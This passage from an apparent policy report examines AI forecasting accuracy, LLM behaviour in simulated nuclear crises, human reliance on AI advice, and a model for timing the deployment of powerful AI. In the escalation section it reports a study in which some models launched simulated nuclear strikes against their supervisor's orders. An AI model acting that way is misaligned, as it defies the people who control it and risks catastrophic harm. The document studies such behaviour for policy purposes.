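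The time left before dangerous agents arrive also affects which tools are worth building. Suppose advisory tools will be ready in two years and will reduce the risk of other catastrophes by 0.05 percentage points a year, but a dangerous kind of agent will arrive in three years with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The tools would have only one year to reduce risk before the agent arrived, for a total benefit of 0.05 points. A tool that cut the agent's risk from 5% to 4%, through better safety research or an agreement between developers, would be worth twenty times as much. On a short timetable, the most valuable tools are therefore those that make AI itself safer. But if automating safety research sped up capabilities even slightly, the agent could arrive before anyone had used the results, which would cancel the gain.

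## How accurate AI forecasts are, and what that says about rare disasters

The case for AI advice depends on AI judging dangers better than the people it advises, and sceptics doubt it can do this where it matters most. Most of the direct evidence comes from forecasting contests, in which AI systems and people give probabilities for future events. The human standard in these contests is the "superforecasters", a small group of people with real forecasting skill. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified them after finding that experts' political and economic predictions were barely better than chance.

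### How ForecastBench keeps score

Tetlock is president of the institute that runs ForecastBench, a widely used test of AI forecasting. Each round has 500 questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's code and data. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction platforms and ask, for example, whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire. For market questions, forecasters can see the platform's own probability, or price, as it stood ten days before their answers are due.

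The basic measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The AI systems and superforecasters on the leaderboard have answered different questions, so raw scores would favour whoever had the easier ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes how the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's squared error. If the price was 70%, a forecaster said 80% and the event happened, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05, so the forecaster did better than the market.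 Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model jointly estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster.

The leaderboard converts the result into a Brier Index:

*(1 − √Brier score) × 100*

On this scale, always guessing 50% scores 50 points and perfect foresight scores 100. The human reference point is the median forecast on each question from 39 superforecasters who answered in July 2024.

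### The parity result and its critics

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

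The institute calculated a p-value for each system, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the data do not show that the superforecasters are better, but there could still be a real difference too small to detect with this many questions. In October, Harford gave index scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning.

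*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticises the human baseline. The superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. AI systems have also had two more years to improve. Good Judgment adds that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are nothing like the novel geopolitical problems its clients bring. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, and Harford wrote in October that it was still collecting them.

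Contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid the problem of an old baseline, because professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, ten professionals answered 99 questions. They could see one another's forecasts and discuss them, which also meets part of Good Judgment's objection about teamwork. The bots could not see the professionals' answers. When the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

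*100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)*

In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots averaged −20 against professional forecasters, roughly the score for giving the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026, it averaged −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the following round, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). In that round, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

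de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people.

### Whether the systems beat the market

A system can look skilled on market questions just by repeating the market price it is given. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Dominus therefore compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests.

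The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price they saw. But three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than even the older price. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the specialised systems' tools, scored 51.5 on market questions when they weren't shown the price and 68.1 when they were. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price.

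Cassi's entry and the superforecaster median came closest to beating the market, and each beat it in a separate test (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that separate tests are fair here because the July dispute had already singled out these two. However, the superforecaster result covers only 57 questions.

In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Alur, Stadie and colleagues tested a system from the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 harder questions from a busy prediction market. The system did slightly worse than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market price did better than the price alone, so it must have found some information that the price did not reflect. Because these were past questions, its searches could have turned up news from after the forecast date. The researchers built software to detect such leaks, and a small live test gave similar results. According to *Pitfalls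 in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the ideal test is to ask about future events and wait for the answers.

The evidence suggests that the best specialised systems now forecast short-term public events about as well as the best people, but it does not show that they are clearly better. Few of them add much information to a good market price.

AI forecasts that are only as accurate as human ones could still be valuable for decision support, because they are much cheaper. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking an AI forecaster for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, for $8, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters can take weeks. In the earlier example, the main limit on the benefit of advice was how often it was available. A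 ministry that can afford a good forecast on every question will have advice more often.

### Why small probabilities barely affect the score

A good Brier score says little about whether a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Suppose an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*. The event happens with probability *p*, for a score of (1 − *q*)², and otherwise the score is *q*². The expected score is

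*p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)*

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from chance and is the same whatever the forecast, so the penalty for an inaccurate forecast is (*q* − *p*)². If the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% and the forecast is 1%, the penalty is 0.009², or 0.000081.

The table compares this with an ordinary error, and with the penalty under a logarithmic rule like the one Metaculus uses.

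| True probability | Forecast | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 1.4 |

Under the Brier score, the penalty for calling an even chance 60% is over 120 times the penalty for overstating a catastrophic risk tenfold. By Dominus's figures, Cassi leads the superforecasters by about 0.005 on market questions, and even that small lead is nearly 60 times the penalty for the tenfold error. A system could therefore top the leaderboard while being wrong by a factor of ten about every rare disaster.

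The same error could reverse a decision. A precaution that costs 0.5% of the harm it would prevent is worth taking if the risk is 1%, but not if it is 0.1%. The Brier score also penalises a tenfold understatement no more than a tenfold overstatement, although the understatement could leave a country unprepared.

The score would barely distinguish between two AI forecasters in Alexander's post. Asked about a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, one gave a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. If 1% were exactly right, the second forecaster's expected penalty would be only 0.00014 higher than the first's, although it rated the treaty more than twice as likely.

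### Too few cases to check

The logarithmic rule is more sensitive to small probabilities, but it still gives little information when few events occur. If one forecaster puts the annual chance of nuclear war at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, the chance of 80 years without a nuclear war is 45% under the first estimate and 92% under the second. Eighty years without one would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about two, and would not show that it was right.

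Accuracy on easier questions also doesn't show whose estimate of a disaster to trust. In 2022, superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 near-term questions, so those results gave no reason to prefer either group's forecasts of catastrophe.

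AI systems have a further problem with extreme probabilities. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge towards 50%, giving perhaps 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. Their system corrects for this by moving its forecasts away from 50%. If such a correction squared the odds, a forecast of 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) would become 69% (2.25 to 1), and a forecast of 1% (1 to 99) would become about 0.01% (1 to 9,801). The correction would change the first forecast modestly but cut the second by a factor of nearly 100. Developers can check it against thousands of ordinary questions, but there are too few disasters to check whether it works for those.

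Forecasts about AI itself seem especially unreliable, which makes the danger of a harmful agent harder to estimate. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI then solved one. One such miss is weak evidence, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters with a good record in politics or economics may be less accurate about AI.

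### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Forecasts in these contests, such as a bot's estimate of how many cars Tesla will deliver, usually have little effect on the events they describe. An adviser's warning, by contrast, is meant to change what happens.

Suppose an AI system gives a 70% chance that an outbreak will spread to three more countries. The health ministry starts testing travellers, and the outbreak stops. The system's Brier score is 0.49, while a rival system that forecast 5% scores 0.0025, and lower is better. If the ministry chose by these scores, it would replace the system whose warning prevented the spread with one that would have given little warning. Sealing some forecasts so that nobody acts on them, as in the counterfactual oracle, would allow a fairer test, but no responsible ministry would ignore a serious warning just to test a system.

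The ministry could instead score the system on smaller, earlier outcomes, such as the number of cases in the next three days, before the ministry's measures have had time to work. This would show whether the system models the spread of the disease accurately, but not whether testing travellers was the right response.

### Predicting an event and choosing an action

A leader deciding whether to mobilise needs to know how mobilising would change the chance of war. This requires conditional forecasts, which estimate the probability of one event if another happens. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Specialists he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

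Even an accurate conditional forecast can recommend the wrong action. Take 1,000 imaginary disputes between states, of which 100 are severe and 900 are mild:

| Type of dispute | Wars when the state mobilises | Wars when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 12 of 80 (15%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Mild | 1 of 100 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| All disputes | 13 of 180 (7.2%) | 20 of 820 (2.4%) |

Mobilising lowers the risk of war in both kinds of dispute. But states mobilise more often when a dispute is severe, so overall, war is three times as common after mobilisation as without it. An adviser that reported only the overall figures in the bottom row would be accurate, but its advice would make war more likely.

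The remedy is to make separate forecasts for severe and mild disputes, and for every other circumstance that affects both the decision and the outcome. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, and forecasting each one would be impractical for a human team but not for an AI system. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a circumstance that matters, such as a private message between the two leaders.

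Choosing well also means deciding what to find out first. The agents in the Bridgewater system choose their own searches and use each result to plan the next one, and Alur and colleagues found that better searches led to better forecasts. But the agents only search existing news. In a crisis, asking a rival a question or sending a reconnaissance aircraft may produce information but may also alarm the rival. An adviser would have to weigh what it could learn against the reaction it might provoke, and forecasting scores do not measure that ability.

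Harford raises a different concern, that officials who only ask a machine for a probability miss the benefit of working through the possibilities together. They might have an accurate forecast but be less prepared to respond to unexpected events.

The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build and defend civilisations, to measure causal judgement directly. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference it made. Nobody can replay a real nuclear crisis this way. Simulated crises show which actions a model chooses, but whether those actions prevent a war in the simulation depends on how its designers assumed the other side would react.

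## How AI models advise in simulated crises, and what people do with the advice

Researchers have to use simulations to study how AI would advise in a nuclear crisis. In the 2026 experiments, models threatened nuclear attack fairly often, but a model's advice matters only if somebody acts on it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. A leader who keeps that control may still read a model's assessment or choose from a list of options that a model wrote.

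### Models as rival leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced its intended action, and then privately chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional fighting, to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options on a scale that reached 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of them, not the scores.

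At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that simulates accidents. Under this rule, each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and the rival could not tell that the escalation was unintended. If the chance is 10%, a side that takes ten such actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An adviser that recommends only limited nuclear steps could therefore still lead a country into all-out war.

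No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 behaved much more aggressively under a deadline. In the nine games without one, it usually showed restraint, and it lost all four of its games against other models. In the twelve games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time it played and won six of eight games against other models. In one game, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a broad nuclear campaign just before time ran out, describing the strikes as "strictly limited". The accident rule turned them into all-out war. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.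 Still, a ministry that tested an adviser only in exercises without deadlines could misjudge how it would behave in a real crisis, where time is short.

The models also forecast each other fairly well on average, but the average was again a poor guide to the rare case that mattered most. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on the 1,000-point scale. In a standoff with a deadline, Claude was close to victory and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. It expected a demonstration of nuclear force at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened a full strategic strike and won.

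The game's rules explain some of this aggression. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory unless its rival conceded more. Civilian deaths did not affect who won, so a nuclear strike could win the game. Some scenarios also included a warning to a leader that the opportunity might not come again.

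However, the rules cannot explain all of it. Under the same rules, two copies of GPT-5.2 played a 40-turn game without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4. The games are better evidence that models differ and that their behaviour depends on the situation than that AI advisers would use nuclear weapons in nearly every crisis.

### Asking for a recommendation

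Jensen and colleagues came closer to testing advice. They asked eight models what a particular state should do in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Half the scenarios were about escalation, and the rest covered arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and efforts to stop it. The researchers varied the state and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

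In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM, and nearly all of these recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. The researchers worry that AI advisers that suggest nuclear threats this often could help make such threats seem normal.

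GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the contrast with Payne's games. Part of the contrast comes from repeated turns. If each side had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, a 16-turn game would have a 48% chance of nuclear use (1 − 0.98³²). That is about half the rate Payne observed, and the contest itself probably accounts for much of the rest.

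The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions.

| Model | Questions on which all five runs agreed | Questions with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

Variation between runs could matter a great deal in a government where many people consult the same model. If the model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks once has a 20% chance of getting that recommendation. If five officers ask separately, the chance that at least one of them gets it is 67%. An official who already favours a threat could then cite that answer and leave out the others.

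A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini, the most consistent model, recommended both "no escalation" and nuclear use more often than any other model. A model could also be cautious in one area and not in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it rejected cooperation on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

The state being advised affected the answers more than the wording did. Averaged across models, the nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because some states do rely more on early nuclear threats. When added sentences said that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned the option of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear answers rose significantly for three models, by four to eight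 percentage points.

### Whether simple changes make models calmer

Earlier studies had found that models escalate. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested showed some escalation. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained on human feedback. That year, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a later study of 12 models in which better reasoning did not solve the problem. Some of these models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

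In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that users can do much to limit escalation without technical skill. They reused the set-up of Rivera and colleagues, in which copies of one model run eight countries for 14 simulated days and choose from 27 kinds of action. Each action has a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They chose a small model, Mistral-7B, because it had little safety training and would be hard to restrain.

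The first change lowered the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The second added up to 50 words to the instructions.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
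| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Nuclear actions disappeared with the de-escalation instruction, although they had been rare without it.

These effects are large for such small changes, but they come from one small model and ten runs per change. The countries still became more aggressive over the 14 days, though by less. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a calmer model was not necessarily a better adviser. A model that always recommended surrender would score well. And if 50 words can make a model much calmer, a user who wants support for an attack can probably make it more aggressive with about as few. A government that relied on careful instructions would therefore have to control who could change them.

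### How far a simulation resembles advice

The moves a model makes while playing a leader are not necessarily what it would advise a real leader to do. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the same choice was a move in an academic game, all nine models played. According to Jensen and colleagues, the study also found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The refusals are only partly reassuring, because military planners also run games, where they could get the answers that some models refuse to give when asked directly.

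A fixed list of options can leave out what a model would otherwise say. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 19% of answers to the escalation questions and 39% of answers to the other questions. On arms control, all 14 responses that rejected the listed options proposed conditional cooperation. Most of the models' alternatives were close to a listed option, so the main results probably hold roughly, but real diplomacy consists largely of setting such conditions. The format also didn't let models request more information or send the other side a private message.

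There is also no way to know which recommendation in an invented crisis was right, since a nuclear threat, for example, might prevent an invasion or provoke a war. Comparing models with people would help, but few studies do so, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same choices as the models.

People may not provide a reassuring standard for judging models, since a model that escalates in a game may be doing what some people would do. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) cites *Proud Prophet*, a 1983 US war game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a series of survey experiments, finds no general human approach to nuclear weapons and warns against assuming that leaders would avoid using them in a deep crisis.

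Developers have since released newer versions of the main models in these studies, which could be more or less aggressive, so the results are most useful as a guide to testing. A government could run its own AI adviser through each simulated crisis many times, with and without deadlines, and let it propose responses that are not on the list.

### When people reject or follow the advice

Officials might accept dangerous advice from an AI system or reject advice that would have saved them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested both possibilities with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age, who had also attended university.

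Each person saw ten images of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds per image to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. The person then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, with a statement about how well tested the adviser was, and could keep or change the first answer. Half of the types of advice were wrong. The main comparison used only the easier images, where people could check the advice for themselves.

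The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right, so they understate how often wrong advice led people to switch. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, adjusted for differences such as age and trust in AI.

The rates for rejecting right advice are much higher, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public, but they are probably inflated. Kahn and colleagues counted a rejection whenever the advice was right and the person kept their first answer, which seems to include people whose first answer was already right. If the advice was right in about half of the trials, the cadets "rejected" it nearly nine times in ten. They had identified 77% of the practice images correctly without help, so many of these "rejections"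 were probably cases where they already agreed with the advice. The experiment gives good evidence that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, but much weaker evidence about algorithm aversion.

A better illustration of aversion comes from 1988, when the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and substituted their own. Their mistake was the opposite of the one Petrov avoided in 1983, when he rightly distrusted a machine that reported an attack. A general rule to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would have helped in only one of these two cases.

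A larger experiment also found reluctance to rely on AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI system than from human intelligence officers. The difference was greatest when many civilians might die, and it disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. However, the study measured willingness to approve strikes, and refusing a strike is a mistake only if the strike was justified.

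Neither experiment reproduces a nuclear alarm. An undergraduate thesis summarised in *AI-nuclear integration* put people in a situation like Petrov's, with an AI system to advise them, and reported evidence of automation bias. All three results can be correct, because people may resist AI advice to kill civilians and still believe an AI warning that their country is under attack.

These experiments may also understate how much people trust reliable machines. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. This supports the earlier concern about officers who know that their warning system is rarely wrong.

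### Whether people and AI do better together

One military experiment found no benefit from giving people an AI adviser, although supporters of decision support often assume that a person and an AI together will do better than either alone. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and others showed short films to 81 Australian officer cadets, who had to decide whether to shoot a person approaching their colleagues. Some films had labels like those an object-recognition AI would produce, and the researchers warned the cadets beforehand that the labels could be wrong.

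Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed the cadets' performance. The cadets seem to have relied on what they could see for themselves, which was reasonable when the weapon or camera was visible on the screen. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Advice should matter more when it contains something the person cannot see, such as a pattern across 500 hospitals, but it is then harder for the person to check.

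A calculation shows why combining the two is harder than it sounds. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of yes-or-no decisions right, a person gets 80% right, and their errors are independent:

- Both are right in 72% of cases.
- Both are wrong in 2%.
- They disagree in the remaining 26%.

If the person always keeps their first answer, the pair gets 80% right, the same as the person alone, and if the person always defers, it gets 90%, the same as the AI alone. To do better than the AI alone, the person has to side with the right answer in more than 69% of the disagreements (18 ÷ 26). The pair could reach at most 98%, if the person sided with the right answer in every disagreement.

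Combining forecasts is easier than deciding case by case whom to believe. Combining Bridgewater's AI forecasts with market prices, for example, gave more accurate predictions than market prices alone. A ministry could record its analysts' forecasts before they see the AI's, then average the two with weights based on past accuracy. This could work for outbreaks and elections, where there are enough past cases to measure accuracy, but hardly for nuclear alarms.

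### AI in current wars

Armed forces already use AI advice in war, mainly to find and choose targets. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, an army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. Ukraine uses systems such as Delta to combine battlefield data and make recommendations, and Israel used the Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza.

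How much people relied on Lavender is disputed. In Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a reader quotes *Black Box Warfare* on reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Those reports would suggest strong automation bias, the opposite of what the same paper found in its experiments. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. If so, the problem was the commanders' rules rather than the operators' psychology, and training the operators would not have solved it.

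The number of recommendations may matter as much as people's attitudes to machines. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. An officer who reviewed all 50 in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each. A system that gives better advice about whom to strike does not necessarily give better advice about whether to fight. Shereshevsky's own concern is that even accurate, lawful recommendations could greatly increase destruction, because armies have often held back partly for lack of targets.

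Targeting is also very different from the decisions that could prevent a nuclear war, although the systems used for each may not stay separate. Fujimoto and Benz note that the US plan for a joint command network, which uses AI to analyse incoming information, includes integrating nuclear command and communications. It is less clear how a rival would react to such a network. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games in which players with at least ten years of national security experience received varying information about how far a rival had adopted AI. This variation had no observable effect on their strategy.

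### Accurate advice that nobody follows

A correct warning can prevent a catastrophe only if the leader acts on it. In the earlier invented example, advice, where present, changed half of the decisions that would otherwise have led to catastrophe. That share depends on how often the advice is right and how often leaders follow it when it is. If the advice is right 90% of the time and leaders follow right advice 55% of the time, it changes about half of the bad decisions and removes about 10% of the hazard. Raising the accuracy to 99% would increase this reduction to 11%. Keeping the accuracy at 90% but getting leaders to follow 80% of right advice would increase it to 14%.

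Simply urging leaders to defer would also make them follow more of the wrong advice. They need a way to tell good advice from bad, and the West Point experiment gives some reason to think they can. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had been thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference. The cadets seem to have responded to evidence of reliability, as a government would want its officers to do.

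Explanations may help too, as they did in the Israeli experiments, but they can also make bad advice more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding increased misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. The safer designs require users to check the evidence. An AI system that reported a missile attack could show which sensors had detected nothing and prompt the officer to confirm this directly with the radar station. That check would take a minute or two, which leaders would have in only some crises.

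## Comparing a danger that builds up each year with one faced once

Several writers ask how long developers should wait before deploying a very capable AI system, as a way to compare background risk, which builds up each year, with the one-off risk of deployment.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Bostrom cites a minimal model of this choice that Binder published in 2021. Until deployment, humanity faces a constant background hazard of extinction, δ. Deploying the system at time *T* carries a one-off extinction risk, *x*(*T*), which falls as safety research progresses. If deployment succeeds, the system ends the background risk for good. The chance of reaching that safe world is

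*P(T) = exp(−δT) × (1 − x(T))*

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance of surviving deployment.

Suppose safety research reduces *x* at a steady rate λ. Differentiating *P*(*T*) shows how the chance of success changes with a little more waiting:

*P′(T) = exp(−δT) × [λx − δ(1 − x)]*

The term λ*x* is the yearly gain in safety. The term δ(1 − *x*) is the yearly cost, because the background hazard destroys some futures in which deployment would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger, so the best time to deploy is when the two are equal:

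*λx = δ(1 − x), which gives x = δ ÷ (δ + λ)*

With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a deployment risk that falls at 10% a year, the threshold is 0.001 ÷ 0.101, or about 1%. When the deployment risk is 10%, waiting another year lowers it by about one percentage point and adds only 0.09 points of risk from the background hazard. When the deployment risk is 1%, the reduction and the added risk are both about 0.1 points.

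The best waiting time is ln(*x*₀ ÷ *x*) ÷ λ, where *x*₀ is the starting risk and *x* is the threshold. For a starting risk of 10%, that is about 23 years.

| Years of waiting | Chance of surviving the wait | Risk at deployment | Chance of reaching the safe world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 95.4% |
| 23 | 97.7% | 1.0% | 96.7% |
| 30 | 97.0% | 0.5% | 96.6% |
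| 50 | 95.1% | 0.07% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 90.5% | Almost none | 90.5% |

Getting the date wrong by a few years hardly matters, since waiting 30 years is almost as good as waiting 23. Deploying immediately or waiting a century would each be more than six percentage points worse.

The best date depends much more on how fast safety improves. If λ were 5% instead of 10%, the best wait would be 33 years. If it were 1%, the best wait would be less than ten years, and developers would deploy at a risk of 9%, because waiting longer would reduce the risk so little. On this model, someone who thinks safety research is nearly useless should therefore want an earlier launch than someone who thinks it makes steady progress. If research achieved nothing, it would be best to launch at once, however dangerous the system was.

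That last result depends on the background hazard never falling without the AI. Extinction is then certain eventually, so any gamble looks better than waiting forever. But suppose a 0.1% annual hazard fell by 2% a year without the AI, as governments improved their safeguards. The hazard over all future years would sum to 0.05 (0.001 ÷ 0.02), and humanity would have a 95% chance of surviving without the AI. Launching would be better than never launching only if its risk were below about 5%.

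### What good advice does to the wait

Advisory tools can change the background hazard before anyone deploys the more dangerous system. In an extension of Binder's model made for this report, if good advice halves the hazard from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, the threshold falls from about 1% to about 0.5% and the best wait rises from 23 to 30 years. Tools that cut background risk therefore strengthen the case for waiting.

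The chance of reaching the safe world rises from 96.7% to 98.0%. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the lower hazard, since developers who still deployed after 23 years would have a 97.9% chance. Some people want a powerful system soon because the world is so dangerous without it. Waiting the extra seven years adds little to the chance of success, but it shows that this reason weakens when a safer tool makes the world less dangerous.

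When the background hazard is much smaller than λ, advice that leaves a fraction *f* of that hazard lengthens the best wait by about ln(1 ÷ *f*) ÷ λ years. Halving the hazard adds about seven years, and removing a tenth of it, as in the earlier example of AI advice, adds about one year.

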